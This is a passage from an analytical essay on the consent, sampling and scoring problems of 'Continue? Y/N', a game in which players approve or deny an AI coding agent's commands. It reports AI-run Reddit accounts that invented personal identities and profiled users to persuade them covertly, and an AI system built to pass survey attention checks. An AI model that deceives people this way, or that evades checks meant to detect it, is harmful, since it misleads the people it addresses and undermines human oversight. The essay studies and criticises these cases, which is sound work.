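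By this standard, players of the ESP Game were like crowdworkers labelling photographs, whereas the results of *Continue? Y/N* are about the players and what they miss. Kaushik, Lipton and London point to a loophole in which one team collects data about something other than the workers, removes the workers' identities and releases the data, and another team then uses it to study the workers. An AI company could do this with a permission game. It could collect approvals as labels of which commands are dangerous, use them to train an automatic checker, and later give the anonymous log to psychologists. Under the Common Rule, the psychologists' study of how people make decisions would have no human subjects.

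## Whether playing counts as agreeing to be studied

Pressing "start" shows that someone wants to play, but not whether they would let the operator record their choices, analyse the records to learn about people, or publish the results and pass the data on. A person can give some of these permissions and refuse others. One player may be glad for a game to save their high score but dislike a researcher studying the mistakes behind it. Another may not mind being part of an average but not want strangers to download their run.

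Some small game sites already make part of this distinction. Smolpxl, a free browser game site, collects anonymous counts of which games people play, to improve the site and see how popular it is. A visitor who accepts this counting hasn't agreed to a study of how they make decisions. The *Privacy Policy* (2026) of Pixel Color Wars, another browser game, describes itself as a "transparency notice" and "not a consent mechanism", and says the makers will ask separately where they rely on consent.

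### Asking, telling, or neither

The operator of a research game could ask for explicit agreement before play, or show a clear notice and let people opt out. Some would say neither is necessary if the records are anonymous and the game is harmless.

The case for asking players first is that people should decide for themselves whether to help with research. Asking first matters more when runs are stored without names, because a player who objects later can't have their run removed if nobody can tell which one it is. However, many people click "agree" without reading, so the click may reflect less understanding than it seems to.

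Supporters of a notice can reply that a screen whose only options are "agree" and "leave" requires people to take part in research if they want to play. If players can turn recording off and still play, they have a real choice, and one sentence that they read informs them better than a form they skip. But an operator can't tell a player who read the notice and didn't mind from one who never saw it, so a link at the bottom of the page is not enough.

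Those who argue for doing neither point out that developers routinely look at where players fail so that they can adjust the difficulty, and that few players object. On this view, publishing the totals does the players no further harm and may help other people. A rule that required consent only from developers who publish would also reward those who keep their findings to themselves. *Terracotta*, a paper about a tool for classroom experiments, similarly argues that a teacher who tries a new method on a whole class is running an uncontrolled experiment, in which students face the same risk of a worse method as in a controlled one. The paper also acknowledges that the public has objected strongly when technologies enrolled users in experiments without asking them.

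Part of that objection may be to experiments as such. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety steps, either on their badges or on a poster. People were more critical of a director who tried both at random to see which worked better than of one who simply chose either. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* calls this pattern the "A/B illusion", after the A/B tests in which websites show different versions to different users.

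Researchers dispute how widely the pattern holds. Mazar and colleagues ran one direct replication and six variations, and concluded that the aversion was neither generalisable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the direct replication had reproduced the effect and that the variations had changed the original scenarios in several ways. The effect therefore seems real in the original scenarios, but it may not extend to many others.

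If people dislike experiments even when both options are fine, an outcry is weak evidence that a study harmed anyone. That doesn't justify skipping consent, because people can reasonably want a say in harmless research too. The aversion has little bearing on *Continue? Y/N* as it stands, since Wauters doesn't describe randomly giving players different versions. It could matter to a team that gave some players 30 seconds and others two minutes.

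### Facebook's news feed

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns an experiment that was close to anonymous and apparently did little harm. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users. It held back some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014. People wrote slightly more negatively when they saw fewer positive posts, and slightly more positively when they saw fewer negative ones. The change amounted to about one word in a thousand.

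Critics objected that Facebook had tried to alter people's moods without telling them. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) wrote that such experiments require manipulating content on a massive scale, "with unknown consequences" for the people involved.

Kramer and colleagues argued in the paper that users gave informed consent when they accepted Facebook's data use policy on joining. Software counted the emotional words, so no researcher read the posts. Defenders added that Facebook always filters the feed, and that users had never given fuller consent to the ordinary filtering. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the project because its researchers had access only to the results.

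The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published an expression of concern but didn't retract the paper. Its editors wrote that the data collection may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Kramer apologised for the way the paper had described the research and for the anxiety it caused, and Facebook later announced stricter internal review.

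Researchers also studied the same question without changing anyone's feed. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), including Kramer, found that rainfall affected the mood of people's Facebook posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it wasn't raining. Ferrara and Yang observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week and used a statistical model to allow for other influences. Both teams analysed posts that people would have written anyway, which avoided the objection to manipulation but left open whether those people had agreed to the analysis.

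### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich joined these arguments through AI-run accounts without telling the other users. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts. The AI tailored some of the comments to the original poster, using another AI model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In 42.9% of the comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience, such as being a trauma counsellor or an immigrant.

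The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Users and moderators objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling without consent. In messages that the moderators published, the researchers replied that the study couldn't have worked if people had known about it. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. A university ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

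Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team's draft paper was taken down. The moderators released an archive of the AI comments with Reddit's permission, and Jaidka and Ahmed used it for their own study. They considered the study exempt from ethics review because machines wrote the posts and nothing in them identified anyone. The forum's users hadn't agreed to this second study either, though analysing the archive exposed nobody to new deception.

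A later experiment weakens the claim that covert persuasion can only be studied without consent. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Participants had agreed to take part knowing they might encounter persuasive information, and the review boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt. Paid volunteers who know they are in a study may react differently from forum users who suspect nothing. Even so, Velez and colleagues were able to study eight weeks of fairly ordinary use without deceiving people who had not agreed to be studied.

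The Facebook users came to read their friends' news and the r/ChangeMyView users came to argue with people, and in both cases researchers secretly altered what they came for. People who open *Continue? Y/N*, by contrast, come to face fake threats and the game provides them, so choosing to play can reasonably count as agreeing to the time limit, the trick commands and the score.

Playing is much harder to read as agreement to research, because a game can look exactly the same whether or not someone will analyse the results. Requiring only that research be anonymous and harmless is also too weak a test, since Facebook's defenders could claim that the company nearly met it. A better test would also require that people knowingly chose whatever the researchers do to them. A game like Wauters's passes that test, so publishing its totals is a minor matter compared with either dispute. Passing the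 test still doesn't give an operator who plans an analysis a reason to leave it off the start screen.

### What players of *Continue? Y/N* could have known

Neither of Wauters's two posts mentions a consent step, a privacy notice or an ethics review, though the game itself may include a notice. The earlier post on scalex.dev invites readers to find out how well they can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Anyone who accepts would expect the game to track their answers for the minute it lasts. They have less reason to expect its author to keep the answers and compare miss rates for 37 threats.

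About six hours and 40 minutes after announcing the game, Wirbelwind added charts that let players compare their scores with everyone else's. Players could work out from these that the server stored results. But the charts didn't show that anyone would analyse each command, and a player who saw them only after a run found out about the storage too late to decide whether to play that run.

People who played before Wauters added the statistics had even less information about how their decisions might be used. If the game kept no record of those decisions, there is nothing to consent to. If it did keep records, analysing them later would be a new use that the players couldn't have foreseen, and nobody could ask for their consent without contact details. Anyone who returned to play again after the change would also have had no reason to think the game was different. A notice on the start screen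 from the day recording began would have made the change clear.

Neither post mentions an age limit, so children may have played too. A child can agree to a one-minute game without being able to judge what it means to be in a study. Asking every player for a date of birth would make players easier to identify from the records, and children could lie. It would be simpler to let anyone play and record only those who say they are adults, though some children would still be recorded.

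The most likely harm is embarrassment, since about a third of runs ended with a negative score. A player who posts a poor score has chosen to reveal it. But staff may feel unable to refuse if a manager sends the link to a team and asks for everyone's results, or if a company uses the game as a test before and after security training, as one player suggested. In a team of five, even an anonymous table of scores may reveal who got which score.

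Releasing the full data could expose individual players in a way that publishing totals wouldn't. Players posted exact results on Hacker News under their usernames, including one score of 2,343. If Wauters released a file of every run and its final score, anyone could search it for 2,343 and probably find that player's run, with every command they had approved or denied. Removing names wouldn't prevent this. Wauters would have to remove the scores and any other details that could match a run to a post. Players who had agreed to appear in a published average wouldn't have agreed to be identified this way.

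### When honesty changes the result

If players had been told on the start screen of *Continue? Y/N* that Wauters wanted to see whether they read the history log, more of them would have read it, and fewer would have approved `npm run analyze`. Researchers call this a demand effect, a change in behaviour caused by what participants think they are expected to do. Knowing they are being studied can also make people more careful.

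Researchers can measure these effects separately. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes a fact-checking experiment in which researchers sent some US state legislators a letter about the risks of having fact-checkers expose their false statements, sent others a letter that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, and sent the rest nothing. Comparing the neutral letter with no letter shows the effect of knowing about the study, and comparing the two letters shows the added effect of the warning.

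In a permission game, the conflict is milder than it looks because players already know they are supposed to catch threats. The operator would only have to withhold the comparisons it will make. Researchers routinely use this kind of incomplete disclosure. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent and then talked with a persuader without being told whether it was a person or an AI. An ethics committee at the University of Oxford approved the design.

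Asking for consent takes little text. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026), an independent researcher, paid people outside the software industry $10 to supervise a simulated assistant through an imaginary day. The consent screen said the study was about collaboration with an AI assistant and would take about 15 minutes. It also said that Yan would record responses without names or contact details, that taking part was voluntary, and that participants could stop by closing the page. Yan reports having had no access to an ethics board. Wauters, who also seems to have worked alone, could have used a similar screen.

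But Yan's screen has weaknesses. It told participants there were "no right or wrong answers". That was true of the opening questions about their preferences, but in the simulated day Yan counted seven of the 18 actions as going beyond the user's request and measured how many of those actions participants blocked. In describing the screen, Yan also doesn't mention telling participants that the study would release its records with identifying details removed. The study ended with a questionnaire and a review of the actions that had gone ahead, and Yan doesn't list a debriefing.

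Anthropic disclosed less in its August 2026 study of permission prompts. The paid testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through a coding session, they saw a dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission prompt. Approving it did nothing, because only the text on the screen had changed. The study needed this secrecy far more than a game would, because it was meant to catch people approving prompts out of habit. Anthropic's article describes the design as standard for a blind study but doesn't mention an ethics review or a debriefing.

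For its analysis of real work, Anthropic used sessions that its safety system had flagged, and only from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. Those users had agreed to have their data analysed, but not to this study. They were asked for more explicit consent than Facebook's users, because opting in is a separate choice from joining. The article doesn't say whether the same condition applied to its general usage figures, such as the share of prompts that users approve.

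A debriefing can make up for some of what researchers hold back. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants were told at the end whether their persuader had been a human or an AI, and which quiz answers were correct. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the debriefing also had to undo possible harm, so everyone whose AI partner had argued for a conspiracy theory had to go through a correction before leaving. These participants had agreed beforehand that some information in the study might be inaccurate, in effect accepting the chance of being misled. Warning participants beforehand and debriefing them afterward is fairer than debriefing alone, which comes too late for anyone who would have refused to take part.

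A public game that stays online can't fully debrief past players without giving away the answers to future ones. *Continue? Y/N* corrects players when they approve a threat, but the correction explains the command, not the study. The results post explains the study, but only to players who happen to find it. The post also links to the game and prints the script behind `npm run analyze`, so anyone who reads it before playing already knows what that command really runs.

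The Morality Game, the University of Michigan platform, has the same problem. The university's review board approved the platform and its pilot studies and exempted them from continuing review, and every participant gave informed consent. The platform publishes its data but hides them from participants' accounts so that players don't learn what the experiments are testing. This protection is weak, because researchers get access with a shared password that Stanley and colleagues print in their paper.

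An operator could also ask after the last prompt whether it may keep the run. Players would know exactly what they were agreeing to, and the question couldn't have affected their choices. But the game would already have recorded them, and people who did badly might be more likely to refuse. Suppose half the players miss 20% of threats and the other half miss 50%, for an overall miss rate of 35%. If 90% of the careful players agree but only 60% of the careless ones do, the miss rate in the remaining data falls to 32%. Asking before the score appears would reduce this distortion, though players who had just seen several warnings would still know roughly how they had done.

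### A notice for the start screen

For a game like *Continue? Y/N*, the best arrangement is to ask before play and also let people play unrecorded. The start screen could show this text above two buttons, "Play and take part" and "Just play":

> This game is also a study of how people respond to an AI agent's requests. If you take part in the study, we'll record your choices and their timing, but not your name or IP address, and publish only combined results. You must be 18 or over to take part. Anyone can play without being recorded. We'll tell you more about the study after the game.

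Most people could read this in about 20 seconds, which is a third of the game's length, and some would leave. Losing them would reduce the precision of the results only slightly. If half the players declined, the margin of error for the disguised `npm run` commands would grow from about one percentage point to about 1.4, still far smaller than the 24-point gap between those commands and the other exfiltration threats.

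The larger risk is that people who decline play differently from those who agree. The operator could count how many players press each button without recording the runs of those who decline, but the count wouldn't show how they would have played. Security professionals might be especially likely to refuse, and if they are also better at spotting threats, the recorded miss rate would be too high.

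The notice might also make people more careful, which would lower the miss rate. The wording limits this by not mentioning threats, misses or the history log. A team could test whether more detail matters by showing half the players a longer notice that explains what the team will count, then comparing the miss rates. Measuring the effect of the notice itself would be harder, because some players would have to see it only after the last prompt, and the operator would have to delete the runs of those who refused. Anyone who thinks agreement must come first would reject that design.

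## Who plays, and what a large volunteer sample can show

The players of *Continue? Y/N* had seen a link, liked the idea and clicked, so they were not a cross-section of developers, even though there was no consent notice to put anyone off. This self-selection can distort the results, because people who choose to play may behave differently from those who don't. Having 40,000 runs doesn't remove the distortion, and can even mislead readers, since a large sample gives a wrong figure a tiny margin of error.

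### Who came to the game

Wauters published no figures on the players' jobs or experience, so the best evidence of who played is the Hacker News discussion under Wirbelwind's announcement. Only a small fraction of players commented, and people who comment tend to have strong opinions, but the commenters were a varied group.

Some had never answered a permission prompt from a real coding agent, including the player who scored −187. Others used agents heavily and had turned off the prompts. atemerev called the Claude Code setting that skips all permission requests "the only way to fly", as long as the agent runs in a container with automatic backups. jMyles hadn't run Claude Code without that setting in "quite some time" and was surprised that people still put up with the prompts. At least three commenters had written their own sandboxing tools for running agents with few prompts or none.

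The game's JavaScript commands also deterred developers who don't use those tools, and two commenters, one of them on a phone, had trouble reading the text on the dark screen. Players passed the link on to co-workers, who may have had the same training and habits.

Whether this mix is a problem depends on whom the results are meant to describe. For the design of permission prompts, they should describe people who use a coding agent and answer its prompts. But the results can also include players who have never used an agent or who always skip the prompts.

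Self-selection could push the miss rate in either direction. A developer who clicks on a post about permission fatigue has probably thought about the subject more than most, which would make the rate too low. But the game also attracted newcomers who didn't know the commands and people who approved everything to see what would happen, and both groups would make the rate too high.

### Runs, people and decisions

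Wauters counted runs, and the results on scalex.dev don't show how many people made them. If 80% of people played once and 20% played three times, the 40,000 runs would come from about 28,600 people, and the repeat players would account for 43% of the runs. They would also have seen some of the answers by their second run.

The figure of 409,000 decisions also overstates the evidence, because decisions by the same person resemble each other. If a player approves everything, ten decisions reveal little more than one. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of decisions per run and r is the correlation between two decisions in the same run. An average run contained about 3.4 threats. If r were 0.3, the divisor would be 1.72, and the roughly 139,000 decisions about threats would carry as much information as 81,000 independent ones.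 The margin of error for the overall miss rate would rise from about 0.25 to 0.33 percentage points, which hardly matters. The correction would matter more in a study of a small group of players or a single rare command.

The difference between runs and decisions may also explain why the headline miss rate, 33.7%, is so close to the highest of the rates for the four categories of threat (11.7%, 23.8%, 33.4% and 35.0%). If 33.7% were the share of all threat decisions that players got wrong, it would be a weighted average of those four rates, with nearly all the weight on the top two. Obviously destructive commands could then have made up at most about 6% of the threats, even if all the rest had been scope violations. If destructive commands and persistent mutations had each made up a tenth, the overall rate would have been below 32%.

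The figures are easier to reconcile if Wauters calculated a miss rate for each run and then averaged the runs, as the phrase "average player" suggests. Suppose one player sees two threats and misses one, while another sees eight and misses one. Their average miss rate is 31%, but together they miss 20% of the threats. The game's freeze after each error would tend to widen the gap between the two rates, because players who make many mistakes have less time for further prompts. The per-run averaging is an inference, as Wauters doesn't describe the calculation. The "mean accuracy" behind the headline might also include answers to safe commands.

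Averaging over runs is reasonable for describing a typical player. Pooling the decisions would be a better way to estimate how often an attack gets through, and would probably give a rate somewhat lower than one in three.

### How a tiny correlation becomes a large error

Self-selection can cause far more error than repeat play or similar decisions. Xiao-Li Meng (2018) gives an exact formula for this error in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*.

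To derive it, give everyone in the population a 1 if they are in the sample and a 0 if they aren't. The share of people with a 1 is f. Each person also has an answer, such as 1 for missing a threat and 0 for catching it. The sample's average answer differs from the population's by the covariance between these two sets of numbers, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the numbers for taking part is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f therefore gives:

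error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it applies to any sample as long as the answers are recorded accurately. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N in a population of N people, but nothing keeps ρ that small when people volunteer.

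For example, suppose 10 million people use coding agents, 34% of them would miss a particular threat, and 40,000 of these users play the game once each and see that threat. Then f is 0.004, the square root is 15.8 and σ is 0.47. If the correlation between playing and missing the threat is 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 15.8 × 0.47, or about 7.5 percentage points. The players would miss the threat 41.5% of the time, and the usual formula for a random sample would give a margin of error of only half a point.

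Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate. It is roughly f / ((1 − f)ρ²). On the assumptions in this example, a sample of 40,000 volunteers would be no more accurate than a random sample of 40 people.

Such a correlation would be hard to notice from the way people joined. About 49 of every 10,000 people who would miss the threat would play, compared with 35 of every 10,000 who would catch it. A headline that appealed slightly more to careless developers could produce that difference.

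Still, 0.01 isn't quite as small as it sounds, because so few people take part that the correlation in this example could reach only about 0.09 even if every player missed the threat. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a voting intention in a large survey of the 2016 US election and supporting Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 chosen at random. With a correlation of 0.005, the error in the game example would fall to 3.7 points and the effective sample size would rise to about 160. If the correlation were negative, players would be more careful than other users and the game would understate the miss rate.

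Nobody can work out the correlation from the game's data alone, because the data only includes people who played. Wauters would need information about the people who didn't.

### Three surveys and an official count

Official figures on COVID-19 vaccination gave researchers a rare chance to measure the error in very large surveys. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues used those figures to check three surveys' estimates of the share of US adults who had received a first dose. In May 2021, a survey that recruited people through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A survey by the polling company Ipsos was only about four points out. It had about 1,000 responses per round, from a panel recruited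 using a random sample of postal addresses. The researchers calculated that in April, a week of Facebook responses gave a less accurate estimate than a random sample of ten people would be expected to give.

Two of these surveys started with better samples than a game has. Facebook invited a random sample of its active users, and the Census Bureau randomly selected households from those whose phone or email details it had. The problems came from who was on the lists and who replied.

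Weighting, which gives more influence to people from under-represented groups, didn't solve this. The Facebook survey adjusted for age and gender but not for education, and its results still under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points. The Census Bureau did adjust for education and race, but its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May.

The Facebook survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), had responded to an earlier draft of this criticism in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said its purpose was to detect trends and compare places. A bias that stays about the same everywhere does little harm to such comparisons. The survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate matched the official ranking poorly in late March, when most adults weren't yet eligible and the states had similar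 rates, but much more closely by early May. Reinhart and Tibshirani calculated that even in March, a random sample would have needed almost 4,000 people to rank the states equally well. They concluded that no single number can describe how good a survey is for every purpose.

The same reasoning supports Wauters's comparisons between threats. The gap between obviously destructive commands and scope violations is so wide that self-selection would have to affect the two categories very differently to reverse their order. The one-point gap between `cat ~/.zshrc` and `npm run deploy` is much less certain.

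But a bias can change over time. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's error had grown from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. A comparison between the game's players in May and in August would carry a similar risk. The early players came largely from Hacker News, whereas later ones could have come from newsletters or the results post itself. If the later players missed fewer threats, that wouldn't necessarily mean developers in general had become more careful.

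### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, had the same problem on a far larger scale. Each session presented 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed, and visitors chose which of two groups the car should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

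Four months after launch, Awad and colleagues added an optional survey about the visitors. According to the *Reporting Summary* form that accompanied the paper (Rahwan, 2018), the team had demographic information for 586,000 people, about a quarter of all visitors. Only 27% of those 586,000 were women.

To address self-selection, the team divided the people who had completed the survey by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and found that no division reversed any of the main preferences. They also reweighted the data to match the make-up of the population. To allow for repeat play, they reran the analysis using only each person's first session, and the results barely changed.

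They also compared the results with the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Players from countries that were culturally closer to the United States in the survey tended to make choices more like those of American players, with a correlation of 0.49. This would be surprising if the players' answers had been mostly noise.

These checks support some conclusions better than others. Comparing male and female players shows whether answers differ by gender among people who enjoy such dilemmas, but not how people who stayed away would have answered. Matching cultural patterns are evidence that the differences between countries are real, but the estimated level of a preference within each country could still be wrong. Awad and colleagues accepted that the sample might not represent each country and told policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. They said the sample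 was arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people most likely to adopt driverless cars early.

Wauters could make a similar argument, since Hacker News readers probably resemble early users of coding agents more than they resemble the general public. But by August 2026, coding agents were no longer just for enthusiasts. Many of the keenest users on Hacker News had also stopped answering permission prompts, so being an early adopter might make someone less like the people those prompts are meant to protect.

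Letting players withhold their data doesn't have to shrink a sample much. Visitors to the Moral Machine could opt out of contributing their data, and did so in 43,979 of 2.86 million completed sessions, or about 1.5%. But more people would probably decline if they had to choose between two equally prominent buttons.

Better sampling cannot fix a badly chosen question either. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine had produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally by making people choose between two groups. When Bigman and Gray asked about the policies in a different way, that preference largely disappeared. This objection would stand even if all 2.3 million players had come from a perfect random sample.

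### Invented scores and automated players

Meng's formula assumes that the recorded answers are genuine, and some of the game's weren't. The false result with 465 decisions in a minute is easy to recognise, because nobody can read almost eight commands a second. Those decisions would make up only about 0.1% of the total, and the median score that scalex.dev reports would hardly change. A fake result with 12 decisions and a score of 1,500 would be much harder to find. Wauters doesn't say whether the August analysis excluded the obvious fakes.

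AI agents could also play the game. One commenter on Hacker News asked whether somebody could run an agent on the questions to see how well it did. An agent that controlled a browser and answered at a normal pace would look like a capable human. If 5% of the runs came from agents that caught every threat, a miss rate of 33.7% across all runs would mean the humans had missed about 35.5% of threats. This error is small, but a game about AI agents is particularly likely to attract people who want to test an agent on it.

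Surveys of developers show how severe the problem can become when participants are paid. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked users of coding agents how they supervise the agents. They recruited some participants through an open link shared on social media and by referral, mainly on LinkedIn, and others through the paid research site Prolific. Both groups could receive $6. After checking the answers, the researchers kept 79 of the 91 responses from Prolific but only 124 of the 492 from the open link.

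Five of the rejected submissions identified themselves as bots or language models. Others were incomplete or duplicates, or came from people who failed attention checks. By far the most common reason for rejection was speed. Completion times from the open link fell into two clusters, one much shorter than the other, so the researchers excluded the 251 responses from that link that took under 13 minutes. They then examined 38 suspicious cases by hand and rejected seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

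That doesn't prove three-quarters of the people using the open link were cheating. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have rejected some honest responses and kept some fraudulent ones. Their main results pointed in the same direction in both groups, so the screening is less likely to have created them.

Attention checks are also becoming less useful. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI system to answer online surveys and found that it passed nearly all the standard checks. In a permission game, a request to run `rm -rf /` can serve as an attention check because almost any attentive person would deny it, but an AI model would recognise that command too.

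*Continue? Y/N* offered no payment, so it gave people less reason to submit fake results in bulk. However, its data would be hard to screen the way Wu and colleagues screened theirs. Answering very fast is a sign of carelessness in a 25-minute survey, but players of the game are supposed to be fast, and the game is meant to reveal when they approve commands without reading them. If Wauters deleted every run with implausibly quick approvals, the remaining players would look more careful than the whole group was. It would be safer to prevent false entries by having the server issue each prompt and time each answer as it arrives. That would stop people from posting invented totals, though not from letting an agent play.

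### A random sample to compare with the volunteers

Asking players three short questions after the last prompt would fill many of the gaps: whether they use a coding agent, whether they normally answer its permission prompts, and whether they have played before. Wauters could then report results for first runs by people who normally answer prompts. The last question would also give a rough count of different players without assigning anyone a lasting identifier. Some people would skip the questions or answer falsely, as in any survey.

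With that information, researchers could weight the players to match users of coding agents in general. They would need reliable figures on those users, such as how many work with JavaScript and how long they have been programming. The companies that make the agents could supply some of these. But weighting corrects only for measured differences. *Continue? Y/N* might attract people who are unusually interested in security at every level of experience, and adjusting for experience wouldn't remove that bias. The usual calculation of effective sample size after weighting wouldn't reveal it either because, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains, the calculation accounts for uneven weights but not for any remaining selection bias.

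The most convincing check would be to compare the volunteers with a random sample. The maker of a coding agent could invite randomly chosen users who have permission prompts turned on to play the same version of the game once. A thousand players would give an estimate of the miss rate to within about three percentage points. Many people would ignore the invitation, so even this group would be partly self-selected. The company could reduce this problem by paying participants and sending reminders. It could also check whether people who accepted only after several reminders played differently from those who accepted sooner.

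If the invited users and the volunteers had similar miss rates, Wauters's headline figure would be a fair estimate of how agent users play this game. If they didn't, researchers could put the difference into Meng's formula to calculate the correlation, which can't be seen in the volunteer data. They could also compare the two groups command by command. If the volunteers' miss rate were ten percentage points too high but the disguised `npm run` commands were still the hardest to catch in both groups, the 409,000 decisions would still be a good guide to which commands people miss most.

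## How the answer key, the score and the clock shape the results

Even a perfect sample of players would give misleading figures if the game marked their answers wrongly. To calculate a miss rate, someone has to decide which commands are threats, and in *Continue? Y/N* Wauters made those decisions. Players who knew the tools well disputed several of them, including the decisions on all three commands at the top of the overblocking list.

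### Commands without a fixed answer

The command `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)` finds and stops the programs using network port 3000, where JavaScript developers often run the site they are building. The game counts it as safe, but players denied it 43% of the time. A commenter, socksy, pointed out under Wirbelwind's Hacker News announcement that these programs can include a browser with the site open, so approving the command might close Firefox. Another player, kqr, had refused every dangerous command in two runs and also denied this one. kqr preferred to run such a simple command personally and know what it would stop.

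Players denied `npm config set registry`, which points npm to a company's internal package server, 59% of the time. One player, eranation, was "50/50" and denied it, reasoning that a company would normally have set the server already and that instructions to change it are a warning sign. Wirbelwind replied on 29 May that an address ending in ".internal" shouldn't work on the public internet, but accepted the point and promised to reclassify the command. The August results on scalex.dev still list it as benign. If it were classified as a threat, the 59% of answers that denied it would be correct and the other 41% would be misses.

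The argument over `cat ~/.zshrc`, which 45.9% of players approved, was about more than whether people keep access keys in that file. One commenter thought any keys there were probably already available to the agent through its environment. Another, who keeps their whole home directory in a repository, saw no scope violation in an agent reading files it had been asked to work on. Wauters thinks the file is sensitive enough that agents shouldn't read it directly.

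Some players based their answers on something other than whether the command was dangerous. trehalose approved a command that would delete a Projects folder because they thought the agent had honestly described what it would do. t-writescode denied a request to read a package file because it seemed a waste of time. Neither answer is much evidence of whether the player could recognise a dangerous command. Real users also have options beyond the game's two buttons, such as asking the agent why it wants to run something.

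For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. They found that the same permission could be acceptable or unacceptable depending on its scope, the task and the environment. In the survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 67.3% said they were less likely to grant one that didn't fit the task. Players of a one-minute game know little about the task or the environment.

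The survey also suggests that some "errors" in the game are sensible habits. Among respondents, 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything. Someone with that rule would deny `rm -rf dist/` however well they understood it. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more comfortable with read-only permissions, yet 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A command like `cat ~/.aws/credentials` only reads a file, but the file holds secrets. This may be one reason scope violations had the highest miss rate of any category.

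Even a player who understands a command can't always tell whether it is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of 290 reports. Prompts show the command rather than what it will do to the user's files, so `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever code the script contains. A cautious player could reasonably deny every command that runs code from the project folder, including `npm run build`, which the game counts as safe.

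The disputed labels probably don't change the miss rate much. If a tenth of the threats shown were disputed and players approved half of those, removing them would lower the miss rate from 33.7% to about 32%. The overblocking figures are less certain, because the disputed commands include the ones that players denied most. Wauters could recalculate both rates without the disputed commands, but that wouldn't undo the effect on players, who had already lost points and time for answers that may have been right.

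### How often reviewers agree

Researchers usually measure how contestable such labels are by having several people label the same items and calculating kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

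In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) reported a kappa of 0.52 among three simulated reviewers who judged 125 actions by coding agents. Turan had a language model play a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Since the instructions gave the reviewers different attitudes to risk, the kappa partly reflects how Turan wrote those instructions. Turan also chose mostly hard cases. The study shows that different attitudes to risk can produce very different answer keys, but it didn't measure how often real developers disagree.

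Human reviewers have agreed more closely on related tasks. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals judged what AI agents had done on phones. Their kappa on the 198 outputs they both labelled was between 0.69 and 0.85, allowing for sampling error. They had the user's instruction, the history, a screenshot and a written safety protocol, while players of *Continue? Y/N* had a short log and a few seconds.

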